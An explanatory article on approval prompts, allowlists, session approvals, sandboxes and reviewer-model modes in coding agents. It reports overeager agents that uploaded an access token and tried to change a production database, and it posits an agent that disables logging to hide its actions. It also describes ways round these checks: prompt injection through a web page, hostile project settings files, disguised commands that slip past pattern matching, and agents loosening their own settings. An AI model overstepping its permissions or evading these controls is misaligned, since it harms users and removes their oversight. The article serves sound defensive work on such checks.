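# Allowlists, session approvals and auto-approve modes in coding and computer-use agents

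## What is a request for approval, and how can a user answer it?

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools to run commands in a shell (a text interface for controlling a computer), edit files, or operate a browser or desktop. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex often work on the user's machine with much of the user's access, so a wrong command can delete work, publish private code or change a system that other people depend on. These products can therefore stop and ask for the user's approval before an action. The user can answer each request as it comes, or authorize actions in advance by saving a rule, approving them for the length of a session, or switching to a mode in which most requests no longer appear.

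### Where the check sits

A language model on its own produces only text. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives the model tools and carries out the actions specified in the model's text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks the request "fix the failing tests" into six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Each step takes at least one tool call, a single action that the agent proposes, and the agent uses each result to choose the next call. A long task can take dozens of calls.

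The model requests an action and the application runs it, which leaves a gap between request and execution. In the loop that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured block containing a tool's name and arguments (for a shell tool, the text of the command). The application runs the operation, sends the output back, and repeats the cycle until the model replies without a tool call. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. The programmer Simon Willison says that the harness, meaning the application, picks the request out of the model's response, probably by a simple text search, and executes it.

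A proposed command is only text until the harness runs it, so the harness can check it first. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Code puts each call through a series of checks. It starts with hooks, which are scripts the user has installed to inspect calls. It then applies deny rules, which block matching calls, and ask rules, which send matching calls to the user. Next it applies the session's permission mode and the allow rules, which let matching calls run. If none of these checks settles the call, Claude Code shows the user a permission prompt. Many calls are settled without one. For example, Claude Code treats a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, as safe and normally runs them without asking.

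Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. A user who writes "never push to the main branch" in the project's instructions changes what the model is likely to propose, but if the saved settings allow pushes, a push that the model proposes anyway will run. This separation also helps when something has gone wrong with the model, because Claude Code compares the text of a command with the deny rules and the model's arguments can't affect the result. A differently worded command might still avoid a match, which is a weakness of this method.

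### One prompt, four answers

Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt for `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and a notice that the command requires approval. The question "Do you want to proceed?" appears below, with four answers.

| Answer | This `npm test` | The next `npm test` | A different command next, such as `npm install` |
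|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Runs | Prompts again | Prompts |
| Yes, and don't ask again for: `npm test *` | Runs | Runs without a prompt | Prompts |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | Runs | Goes to a second AI model for review | Goes to a second AI model for review |
| No | Does not run | Prompts again | Prompts |

A plain yes approves one run of the command. The user can attach a comment, but Claude Code passes it to the model only after the command has finished, so the comment can affect only what the model does next.

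The second answer saves a rule in a settings file at the root of the repository, the folder that holds the project and its history. The rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also covers `npm test` with options after it. Neither the prompt nor the rule shows what `npm test` will do. A file in the project defines that, and the agent can edit the file, so what the command does can change after the user approves it.

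Choosing "Yes, and switch to auto mode" approves the command and changes how Claude Code handles the rest of the session, while the answer directly above it affects only one family of commands. In auto mode, most edits inside the project folder run immediately, and most other actions that could do damage go to the second model for review. The user's own rules still largely apply. According to Anthropic, a narrow rule that allows exactly `npm test` still lets that command run without review, and an ask rule still produces a prompt. The option doesn't appear when an ask rule or a hook forced the prompt, because auto mode would show that prompt anyway.

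Answering No blocks the command. If the user adds a comment, Claude Code sends it to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the agent keeps working. Without a comment, a No in the main conversation ends the agent's turn. Two of the four answers make later prompts less frequent, but neither form of No changes the settings. To make a refusal permanent, the user has to write a deny rule by hand.

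This prompt appears in manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most edits, commands and network requests. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode by default, so a user who has changed no settings usually starts in the mode that the third answer switches to.

Products give these arrangements different names, so it helps to define a few common terms. An allowlist is the set of a user's allow rules. Actions that match a rule run without a prompt, and the second answer adds a rule to the list. A session approval covers similar actions until the current session ends. In Claude Code, permission to edit files works this way, as does permission for a restricted command to contact a new internet host. Anthropic explains that even a plain yes to a new host lasts for the session, whereas a plain yes to `npm test` allows only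 one run.

A permission mode is a setting that determines which kinds of action an agent can take without asking the user. Auto-approve modes let most actions run without the user's confirmation, and there are two kinds. In a bypass mode, such as Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` or Codex's "full access", almost nothing checks an action before it runs. In a model-reviewed mode, such as Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called the reviewer model, allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

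### Approval and sandboxing

A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on which files and network addresses a command can reach, regardless of who approved it. Like approval, it makes it safer to leave an agent unattended. Approval determines whether a command may run, and is decided before execution based on the command's text and, where there is one, the reviewer model's judgment. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits while the command runs, so, as Anthropic notes, they hold even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests.

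In the `npm test` example, a package that the tests load could contain hostile code that tries to alter a start-up file in the user's home folder and send a private key to an unknown server. The user's approval would not prevent this, because the user saw only two harmless words. By default, Claude Code's sandbox would block the change to the start-up file, because sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. In manual mode, it would also hold the connection until the user allowed the new host. It would not stop the code from reading the key, because commands can read almost the whole computer by default.

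A sandbox can also allow an action that the user didn't want. Anthropic mentions the case of a sandboxed command that deletes the entire project folder. The sandbox allows this because the folder is inside its boundary. Catching such a command takes either a rule written in advance or a reviewer, human or model, who compares the command with what the user asked for.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes the same distinction between the sandbox, which sets technical boundaries, and the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. Codex applies its sandbox automatically under the default permissions and asks mainly when a task needs to go outside it, whereas Claude Code leaves its sandbox off until the user or an administrator turns it on. Full access in Codex removes both the sandbox boundaries and the approval prompts.

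A sandbox can also take the place of approval prompts when its automatic approval is enabled. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* compares this with two other settings. In auto mode, a reviewer model replaces the prompt, and under the flag that skips permissions, nothing does. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start, so the agent's built-in file-editing tools still depend on permission rules and modes.

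When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox. In manual mode, this retry normally triggers another prompt, but according to Anthropic, an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. Unless a stricter setting forbids such retries, a user who chose "don't ask again" for `npm test *` has therefore also allowed the tests to run unsandboxed, although the wording of that answer doesn't suggest this.

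### What the prompt guards against, and what it costs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the reviewer model, gives four reasons why an agent that is meant to help might propose something dangerous.

- Overeagerness: the agent has the right goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. Asked to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a repository), one agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete a batch of them. The user may have meant only the local copies.
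- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches. It might delete a database as a disposable test copy when colleagues are using it.
- Prompt injection: an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. A web page might tell it to ignore its earlier instructions and run a script from the attacker's server.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. An invented example would be an agent that switches off logging to hide what it does next.

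The post contains no real case of a misaligned model. Anthropic wrote that it checks every model it releases for misalignment but did not see it in practice. This is a developer's statement about its own models, made when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reviewer, and should be weighed as such. The post gives more concrete evidence of overeagerness. Anthropic attributes two incidents in its internal log of agents' misbehavior to it. One agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change a production database, meaning one in live use.

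Overeager actions are hard to spot in an approval prompt because they look like sensible problem-solving, and there may be no hostile text to notice. The prompt may even include a reassuring description written by the agent. Anthropic removes such descriptions, along with the agent's other prose, from what the reviewer model receives so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision, but human reviewers see prompts without this filtering.

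The remedy for a strange command is to block it, whether it comes from an attacker or a misunderstanding, so the user only needs to notice that it is strange. Approval fatigue is the decline in that attention as a person answers many permission prompts. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the prompts in Claude Code. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, and finding out whether people catch the bad ones would take separate evidence. But the figure does show how easily people could form a habit of approving without reading, since someone who does this will seldom notice a problem when approval is nearly always the right answer. Anthropic said in its announcement of the sandbox that constantly approving prompts can make development less safe.

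Each prompt gives the user a chance to stop harm, but it also uses attention that later prompts need. That chance matters more when an action is hard to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic warns that this does not work for actions on remote databases or deployments. A user who spends an afternoon approving test runs and small edits, most of them easy to repeat or undo, may have little attention left for a request to change a live database.

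## How does an allowlist decide whether a command may run?

An allowlist lets the commands it covers run without a prompt, which saves the user's attention. The harness compares a command's text with the patterns in the user's saved rules to decide whether the command is covered. The same text always gets the same result, but the harness does not determine what the command will do. This section uses Claude Code as its detailed example because Anthropic documents its matching closely.

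### What a rule looks like

A Claude Code rule has the form `Tool` or `Tool(specifier)`. The tool is a type of action, and the specifier narrows the rule to certain uses of it. `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, so the rule `Bash` on its own matches every shell command. `Bash(npm run build)` matches only that exact command. `Read(./.env)` matches reading the file `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and access keys.

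Most rules need to cover a family of commands, so the user writes an asterisk in place of the part that varies. Anthropic explains that the asterisk in a Bash rule can match text that includes spaces, but the words before it must match as written. Its position therefore affects which commands the rule allows. For example, the program git records a project's versions, and the command `git log --oneline main` lists past changes. The subcommand, `log`, selects the operation. `Bash(git log *)` allows only `git log` commands, while `Bash(git *)` allows every git command, including those that discard unsaved work or send code to a shared server.

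An asterisk in the middle of a rule is easier to misread. In `Bash(git * main)`, the asterisk takes the place of the subcommand, so the rule matches `git push origin main` as well as `git merge main`, even though it looks like a rule about the main branch. The asterisk also matches any options placed before the subcommand, and one of those options makes git run another program. In May 2026, the sample settings in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still included this rule. Claude Code now warns at startup about an allow rule with an asterisk before the subcommand.

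A space before the `*` can change which commands a rule covers. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls`, which lists files, with or without arguments. `Bash(ls*)` also matches `lsof`, a different program.

### Why a narrow allow rule can't override a broad deny rule

Several rules can match the same command. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later match is more specific.

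Suppose a team denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, and a developer allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists stored data. The developer's rule has no effect because Claude Code checks deny rules first. Ask rules also take precedence over allow rules, so Claude Code prompts the user even when a narrower allow rule matches the command.

This order makes deny rules easier to rely on. Allow rules can come from several settings files, and users add to them whenever they choose "don't ask again". If a specific allow rule could override a deny rule, anyone who wrote a deny rule would have to check all those files for exceptions. However, users can't combine the two rules above to express "no AWS commands except this one". A user who wants that result in manual mode can leave out the deny rule and keep the narrow allow rule. Claude Code then runs the listing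 command and asks before running AWS commands that change anything.

File rules offer a limited exception, which the user must write in the deny list. For example, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`.

If a deny rule covers the whole `Bash` tool, Claude Code hides the tool from the model, so the model can't propose shell commands. If the rule has a specifier, as in `Bash(rm *)`, the model can still propose an `rm` command, but Claude Code blocks it.

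### How Claude Code prepares a command for matching

One line of shell text can contain several commands. The operator `&&` runs a second command if the first succeeds, a semicolon runs one after the other, and `|` feeds the output of one into the next. Claude Code splits the line at these and similar operators and checks each part. The line can run without a prompt only if every part is approved, by an allow rule or in some other way. If any part matches a deny rule, Claude Code blocks the whole line. It also looks for such parts inside nested commands and loops.

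Claude Code also splits compound commands when it saves rules. When a user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses "don't ask again", it saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` doesn't need one. That rule then applies whatever command comes before the `&&`, provided that command is also approved. One answer can save up to five rules.

Some programs only run another program under certain conditions. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` runs the tests but stops them after 30 seconds. Claude Code removes `timeout` and a short, fixed list of similar wrappers before matching, so a rule for `npm test *` also covers this command. It doesn't remove tools such as `npx` or `docker exec`, which also run whatever command follows them. Anthropic warns that a rule like `Bash(devbox run *)`, for a tool that runs commands in a development environment, would match a command that deletes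 files as well as one that runs tests. It recommends a separate rule for each inner command, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands that need no allow rule, such as `ls`, `grep`, `cat`, `find`, `pwd`, `diff` and the read-only forms of git. Users can't edit this set, but they can write an ask or deny rule for any command in it. Claude Code also checks for unsafe uses of these commands. In manual mode, it still prompts before using `find` to delete files. If `ls` saves its output to a file, Claude Code checks the destination against the rules for editing files. It also prompts before changing to another folder and running git there, even when both parts only read, because git can run scripts stored in the new folder.

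In doubtful cases, these checks usually prompt the user. Claude Code prompts when it can't fully parse a command, and always prompts in manual mode when a command is longer than 10,000 characters. It also matches allow rules more strictly than deny rules. If a command begins by setting a variable, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, an allow rule still matches if the variable is on a list of known safe ones, while a deny rule matches whatever the variable is. When a command reaches a file through a shortcut, an allow rule must match both the shortcut and the file it leads to, but a deny rule needs to match only one of them.

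### Three rules and five commands

Consider a session in manual mode, with the sandbox off and these three rules:

- Allow `Bash(npm *)`
- Ask `Bash(npm publish *)`
- Deny `Bash(git push *)`

`npm publish` uploads a package for other people to install, and `git push` sends saved changes to a server.

| Proposed command | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `timeout 30 npm test` | Runs | Claude Code removes `timeout 30`, and the rest matches the allow rule. |
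| `git status && npm test` | Runs | `git status` is read-only, and `npm test` matches the allow rule. |
| `npm publish` | Prompts | The ask and allow rules both match, and Claude Code checks ask rules first. |
| `npm test && git push origin main` | Does not run | The second part matches the deny rule, which blocks the whole line, tests included. |
| `git commit -m "Fix tests"` | Prompts | No rule matches, and a commit changes the repository, so manual mode asks. |

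Only the last outcome depends on the mode rather than on a rule. In auto mode, that command would go to the reviewer model.

The fourth command in the table fails because of the push, so the tests don't run either, even though the user allowed them. The agent would have to propose the tests again separately.

### Why text is a weak guide to effect

The allow rule in this example has only one fixed word, `npm`, so it covers commands with very different effects. `npm test` runs the project's tests, `npm install` downloads other people's code, and `npm run <name>` runs whatever script the project defines under that name. A user who wrote the rule with tests in mind has also approved the other two.

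Adding a subcommand to a pattern helps more than adding the arguments that follow it. Anthropic calls patterns that specify arguments "fragile" and gives the example of `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, a rule meant to let the download program `curl` reach only GitHub. The rule fails to match a GitHub address that begins with `https` or comes after an option.

When an allow rule fails to match a command it should cover, the user usually gets an unnecessary prompt. A missed match is more serious for a deny rule, because the forbidden action may run if another rule or the current mode permits it. Anthropic says a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, a deny rule for a file applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to the shell commands it recognizes, but not to a Python script that opens the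 file directly.

Allowlists can also be circumvented deliberately, since, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, disguised commands can evade the matching in VS Code.

The mismatch between text and effect is greatest for interpreters, which are programs that run code written in a particular language. The command `python tidy.py` names a file, and the file's contents determine what happens. A rule such as `Bash(python*)` therefore permits almost anything a program can do with the user's access, including deleting files, changing settings and contacting a server. If the agent writes `tidy.py` as an ordinary step in its task and makes a harmful mistake in it, the command looks the same as it would for a harmless script.

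Such rules would undermine auto mode in particular. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies the user's rules before it sends anything to the reviewer model, and most edits inside the project folder also skip the reviewer. With a rule allowing Python, the agent could write a script and run it without the reviewer model seeing either step. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code therefore suspends allow rules that effectively let the agent run any code, and it restores them when the session leaves auto mode. The suspended rules include `Bash(*)`, rules that name an interpreter followed by an asterisk, and rules for the `run` commands of package managers, the programs that install a project's outside code.

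Anthropic suspends patterns that let the agent choose what to run, but keeps narrow rules that allow one known script, such as `Bash(npm test)`. This is a compromise, because the agent can edit the code that the command runs. Suspending the narrow rules too would send each test run to the reviewer and leave the allowlist with little purpose.

### How other products match commands

Codex, Cursor (an AI code editor) and VS Code also compare commands with saved patterns, but similar-looking entries can have different effects in different products.

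| Product | Example of an allow entry | What else a rule can do | When entries conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `Bash(git log *)` | Ask or block | Block beats ask, and ask beats allow |
| Codex | `["gh", "pr", "view"]` | Ask or block | Block beats ask, and ask beats allow |
| Cursor's editor | `git status` | Nothing: the terminal list only allows | No conflict can arise |
| VS Code | `"mkdir": true` | Ask | Ask beats allow |

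Codex compares a command's arguments one by one with those listed in a pattern. In OpenAI's *Rules*, the pattern in the table matches `gh pr view 7888`, which uses GitHub's command-line tool to show a proposed change. It doesn't match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. A user can permit alternatives at one position, such as `view` or `list`, without permitting the program's other commands.

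An allow decision in Codex lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Ordinary work inside the sandbox generally needs no allow rule, so these rules are mainly for exceptions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the company itself lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and that rules can block particular dangerous commands or require approval for them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise prefixes such as `["cargo", "test"]`. That command compiles and runs a Rust project's tests, so even a recommended prefix lets project code run outside the sandbox.

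Codex is also more cautious than Claude Code about splitting compound commands. It splits a script of plain words joined by operators such as `&&`, checks each part, and applies the strictest result to the whole script. If the script contains variables, wildcards, loops or redirected output, Codex treats it as one command. An allow rule for `git add` therefore doesn't approve such a script just because it contains `git add`.

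Cursor's editor has the simplest format, in which an entry matches any command that begins with the same words. The entry `git` covers `git status` and every other git command, but not the separate program `gitk`. One sample list in Cursor's *permissions.json reference* contains `git`, `npm`, `yarn`, `pnpm`, `cargo` and `make`. Each entry covers a whole program, and several of these programs exist largely to run code that the project defines. Claude Code's auto mode suspends some rules for this kind of command, but Cursor's model-reviewed mode runs any command on the allowlist at once, without the sandbox or the reviewer model. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists separate protections that can still require approval, including one for deleting files.

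Cursor's command-line tool has its own permission system, which the editor's settings don't control. According to Cursor's *Permissions*, it has both allow and deny rules, and deny rules take precedence. A user could therefore block `rm` in the command-line tool without blocking it in the editor.

In VS Code, users mark a command as `true` to run it automatically or `false` to require approval. They can also write rules as regular expressions, which describe text patterns more exactly than an asterisk can. By default, VS Code checks each part of a compound command, and all parts must match a `true` rule. Microsoft stresses that `false` doesn't block a command. The user can still approve it when prompted, unlike a command that matches a deny rule in Claude Code. In sessions that use Microsoft's Copilot harness, the prompt may not appear, because the harness can approve read-only and sandboxed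 commands before checking the rules.

Microsoft also says that when VS Code splits commands for the zsh and fish shells, it parses them as Bash and can miss differences in syntax. Both Microsoft and Cursor describe their allowlists as a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary.

### Rules for websites and external tools

Rules for web addresses avoid some of these problems because the program can pick out the domain, the part of the address that names the site, and compare only that. In Claude Code, `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` lets the agent's page-fetching tool request pages from that domain. It doesn't cover subdomains such as `api.example.com`, which need `*.example.com`.

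An asterisk at the end of a domain matches less than one in a Bash rule. `example.*` matches `example.org` but not `example.evil.com`, because the asterisk here can't match a dot. Otherwise an attacker could register a domain that fits the pattern. In Codex's network rules, `*.example.com` covers only the subdomains, while `**.example.com` also covers the main site, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

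A domain rule for one tool doesn't restrict the others. If the user limits Claude Code's page-fetching tool to GitHub but allows `curl` in the shell, the agent can still use `curl` to reach any address. The same rule can also allow more than the user expects, because Claude Code adds an allowed domain to the list of addresses that sandboxed commands can contact.

When an agent fetches a page, the request may send out private data, and the reply may contain hostile instructions. VS Code's older Local harness, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, has a separate approval for each risk, so approving a request to a domain doesn't also approve adding the reply to the conversation.

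Agents also reach databases, issue trackers and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Programs called MCP servers supply the tools, and rules identify each tool by its server's name and its own. In Claude Code, `mcp__github__get_*` covers every tool whose name begins with `get_` from a server called `github`. A similar rule in Cursor is `github:get_*`.

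Such a rule depends on a name that the server's developer chose, and a tool named `get_report` may do more than read. Claude Code limits this danger by requiring an allow rule to name a particular server. It ignores `mcp__*`, which matches every MCP tool, in an allow rule but accepts it in a deny rule. Cursor accepts `*:*`, which allows all tools from all servers, though its command-line documentation advises caution.

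Some products check a tool's name and also labels that describe what it does. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, Codex always required approval for tools labelled as destructive, even if they were also labelled read-only. Codex relies on the tool's own description, so this rule might miss a destructive tool that lacks the label.

### The case for rules

Despite these weaknesses, rules have the advantage of being deterministic, unlike a reviewer model that considers a command's purpose. The same command under the same settings always gets the same answer. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, the announcement of its model-reviewed mode, warns that the reviewer model is non-deterministic and can be too permissive or too strict. For strict control, Cursor recommends using the allowlist and having the user approve all other calls.

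People can also inspect rules before an agent acts on them. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists every rule and the file it comes from, and a team can review changes to shared rules as it reviews changes to code. Codex also lets users attach examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match. It checks the examples when it loads the rules, and a separate command shows which decision a proposed command would get. Users can therefore discover that a pattern is too broad before the agent runs a command that the pattern wrongly allows.

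Comparing text also takes almost no time or money. When Claude Code makes a separate request to a reviewer model, it sends part of the conversation with the proposed action and waits for a reply before running anything. On Enterprise plans and accounts that pay for direct access to the model, these requests count toward the customer's usage. An agent that runs the same tests forty times in an afternoon gains little from having each run reviewed.

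Rules also last longer than instructions given in conversation. In auto mode, a user can write "don't push", and the reviewer model will treat this as a reason to block pushes. But the reviewer relies on rereading the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost if Claude Code drops that message when it shortens a long conversation. A deny rule reliably stops the usual form of a push, so it protects well against an agent's ordinary mistakes. Anthropic recommends one to anyone who wants a "hard guarantee", but that is too strong, since Anthropic itself warns that a deny rule may miss the same action in another form. It advises using the sandbox when a limit on files or network access must hold however the agent words its command.

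## How long does an approval last, and who can grant it?

A one-time approval covers one command, while a saved allow rule applies until someone removes it. Products also offer scopes in between, such as the current session or repository. The scope matters because an agent may use an approval long after the user has forgotten giving it, and in circumstances the user never considered.

### From one action to a whole organization

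| Reach | Claude Code | Codex | VS Code (Copilot harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | "Yes" | Approve once | "Allow Once" |
| One session | File edits | Approve that type of action for the session | "in this Session" |
| One repository | "Don't ask again" for a shell command | Rules file in the project | Folder approvals for files |
| One user's machine | Rules in the user's own settings | Command added to the allow list | "Always Allow" |
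| One organization | Managed settings | Requirements file | Managed settings |

In Claude Code, how long an approval that covers more than one action lasts depends on the type of action. An approval for file edits ends with the session, while "don't ask again" for a shell command continues to apply in that repository, even though a command's effects are often harder to undo. However, the command approval covers only the family of commands named in the prompt, while the edit approval covers changes the user hasn't seen yet.

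According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers these broader approvals only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. Other prompts offer only one-time approval. For example, `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, which deletes every file matching a pattern, needs approval each time in manual mode unless the user has installed a hook that approves it.

Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI (2026). They can also add a command to the allow list from Codex's terminal interface. OpenAI says Codex saves this rule in the user's home folder, so it applies in every project the user opens. Suppose a developer adds `npm test` while working on her own code and later downloads a stranger's project. The same command now runs the stranger's test script. Because an allow rule in Codex also lifts the sandbox, the script has much of the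 developer's access to the computer. A rule saved from Claude Code's prompt would have applied only in the first repository.

VS Code lets the user choose the breadth and duration of an approval separately. Microsoft says that in sessions that use the Copilot harness, a command approval can cover either the exact command or a prefix such as `npm run build`. A web approval covers one host, so approving `https://example.com` doesn't cover its subdomains. Approval for a file's folder can extend to the whole Git repository that contains it, but reading and editing need separate approvals. "Always Allow" saves the choice for future sessions, even for file edits, whereas in Claude Code an approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

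For terminal commands, "Always Allow" updates the user's own settings, so users can approve a command either for the current session or for every project on the machine. The older Local harness still offers approval for a single workspace. Approvals on a remote machine stay there, and VS Code doesn't copy the user's local approvals to it.

Some products rely mainly on session approvals. GitLab's agent, for example, discards them when the session ends. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* proposes saving them in a file so that users "don't start from scratch every session", but GitLab has paused the work.

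### What a session approval can miss

A session approval expires when the session ends, so a hasty approval can't authorize anything in later sessions, and the user doesn't have to find and delete an old rule. But the user has to answer the same prompts again in the next session. During a session, the approval depends on the wording of the command, even though the situation in which the command runs can change.

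Suppose a developer is adding a field to an app's database, using an agent in VS Code with manual permissions. In the first hour, the agent asks to run `npm run migrate`, a project script that applies pending changes to whichever database is specified in the project's `.env` file. The file then points to a disposable copy on her laptop. She expects to run the script many times, so she approves it for the session. This is sensible because the worst result is a broken copy that takes a minute to rebuild.

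In the third hour, a customer reports missing orders. The developer replaces the database address in `.env` with the live database's address so the agent can look at the records. The agent notices that the live order table lacks the new field, mistakes this for the cause, and proposes `npm run migrate` again. The command matches the approval and the session hasn't ended, so the script changes the live database without a prompt.

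The developer approved changes to a disposable database, but VS Code recorded an approval for a three-word command. If she had started a new session for the customer's problem, the old approval would not have applied. She could also have set a rule requiring approval for this command, because such rules override session approvals in VS Code.

Ending an approval when the session ends gives less protection as sessions grow longer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, whose agent worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. An approval that lasts for such a session can still apply after the user has stopped work for the day.

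### Approvals and prohibitions in conversation

In auto mode, the user can also approve or forbid an action in an ordinary message, because the reviewer model reads the user's messages along with the proposed action. According to Anthropic, an approval takes effect only if it names both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

What counts as a specific approval depends on the action. A force push, for example, can replace a branch's history on the server and erase colleagues' work. The message "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block because it names only the action. In Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push, but "force-push this branch" does.

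| Blocked action | What the user's message has to name |
|---|---|
| Force-pushing | The push and the branch |
| Deleting a folder whose path the reviewer can't work out | The exact path |
| Committing content from a sensitive local store, such as a browser profile | The source and the destination |
| Putting a customer's email address in a proposed code change | The detail and who will receive it |
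| Committing a script that will send secrets elsewhere when it runs | What the script will do, as well as the commit |

An approval normally covers one action. If the user allows one force push and the agent proposes another an hour later, the reviewer blocks the second unless the user said the permission was ongoing. So the developer in the database example could approve a change to the test copy without approving a later change to live data, if the reviewer noticed the difference. For a routine action, Anthropic suggests adding an exception in plain English to the reviewer's settings, so the user doesn't have to approve it each time.

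Anthropic divides the reviewer's prohibitions into soft ones, which a specific request or a saved exception can override, and hard ones, which neither can. The built-in hard rule forbids sending data out without authorization. To allow an action that the reviewer blocks, the user has to leave auto mode and approve it at the permission prompt.

Prohibitions need less precision. A plain "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying" is enough, and it stands until the user lifts it. The agent can't lift it by deciding that a condition, such as the review, has been met.

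Approvals and prohibitions can both be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation. If an approval is lost, the reviewer blocks the action and the user has to repeat the message. Losing a prohibition is more dangerous because the default rules then apply again. Auto mode's defaults let the agent push to any ordinary branch of the repository, including the main one, so losing a "don't push" instruction can lead to a push the user had forbidden.

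This shortening happens when the conversation fills the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. VS Code then automatically summarizes earlier messages, according to Microsoft's *Your first agent session*. An instruction from the start of a long session is therefore at particular risk of being lost. An ask rule for `git push` doesn't depend on the conversation, and it leaves auto mode on for everything else.

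### Who may loosen the settings

Some settings files belong to the user and stay in the home folder, while others belong to a project and go to everyone who downloads the repository. Teams use project files to share rules, but a stranger can also use them to propose settings for someone else's computer.

An attacker could publish a useful-looking project with a settings file that turns off prompts and documentation that tells agents to run a script. A developer downloads the project and asks an agent to get it working. The agent reads the documentation and proposes running the script. If the harness applied the project's settings file, the script would run immediately, on the attacker's approval instead of the developer's.

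Claude Code therefore ignores some permissions set by a project. If a project's settings select bypass mode, the session starts in manual mode. If they select auto mode, Claude Code ignores both that setting and the user's own default, and uses its built-in default. The built-in default is now auto mode in most terminal sessions, so a user who has chosen manual mode in her own settings would apparently start in auto mode after opening such a project. She can prevent this by choosing the mode with a flag when she starts Claude Code.

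Other modes, such as `acceptEdits`, take effect when a project's settings file sets them. `acceptEdits` lets the agent edit and delete files inside the project folder without asking. A project's settings can therefore loosen a user's starting mode this far, but they can't turn off the checks altogether.

Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them and asks whether to trust the folder. Deny and ask rules apply without this step because they only restrict the agent. Allow rules in the user's own local settings file normally apply without it too, but if git tracks that file, Claude Code treats it as part of the repository and holds back its allow rules.

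The trust dialog appears only in interactive sessions. For automated runs in a repository someone else wrote, Anthropic advises deciding beforehand which of the project's settings and scripts to load.

The reviewer model also ignores exceptions to its rules that appear in a project's settings, because otherwise a repository or a build step could add exceptions. It does read `CLAUDE.md`, an instruction file that a project can include, so a project's author can still influence the reviewer, though Anthropic's example instruction, "never force push", makes the reviewer stricter.

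Codex follows a similar principle and loads a project's command rules only if the user has trusted the project. Cursor gives project files more influence. According to Cursor, it merges the user's plain-English instructions for the reviewer with the project's, so a project can list actions that the reviewer should lean toward allowing. The project's file also takes precedence over the user's in limiting which files the agent can read. If so, a project could restore the agent's access to files outside its folder after the user had restricted it, unless the team's administrators had set their own policy.

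An agent could also try to loosen its own settings, so Claude Code doesn't let an allow rule in a settings file approve changes to its configuration folders in advance. In modes that prompt, the user can approve edits to the project's `.claude` folder for a session, but not permanently. In auto mode, such edits normally go to the reviewer. By default, the reviewer also blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to the terminal window running Claude Code, which could change the agent's permissions.

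Add-ons called mods can also approve actions. If the machine has no managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login, an installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. Users who rely on deny rules therefore need to know which mods can approve calls.

### What administrators can enforce

An organization may not want each employee to decide how much an agent can do. Its administrators can distribute managed settings for Claude Code, which override user settings, project settings and options typed at startup. They can ban bypass mode, auto mode or both. A ban on auto mode can take effect during a session and switch the session out of that mode. Administrators can also make Claude Code ignore permission rules from any other settings, so rules that employees save from prompts have no effect.

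Managed instructions for the reviewer are weaker than managed deny rules. Developers can add their own exceptions, which Anthropic warns can override an organization's soft prohibition. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in managed settings for actions the organization wants to block regardless of the developer's wishes.

A setting may change only the mode a session starts in. For example, under Anthropic's configuration for organizations subject to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, Claude Code sessions start in manual mode unless something else selects a mode. Auto mode and bypass mode remain available, so an administrator who wants to prevent their use has to disable them separately.

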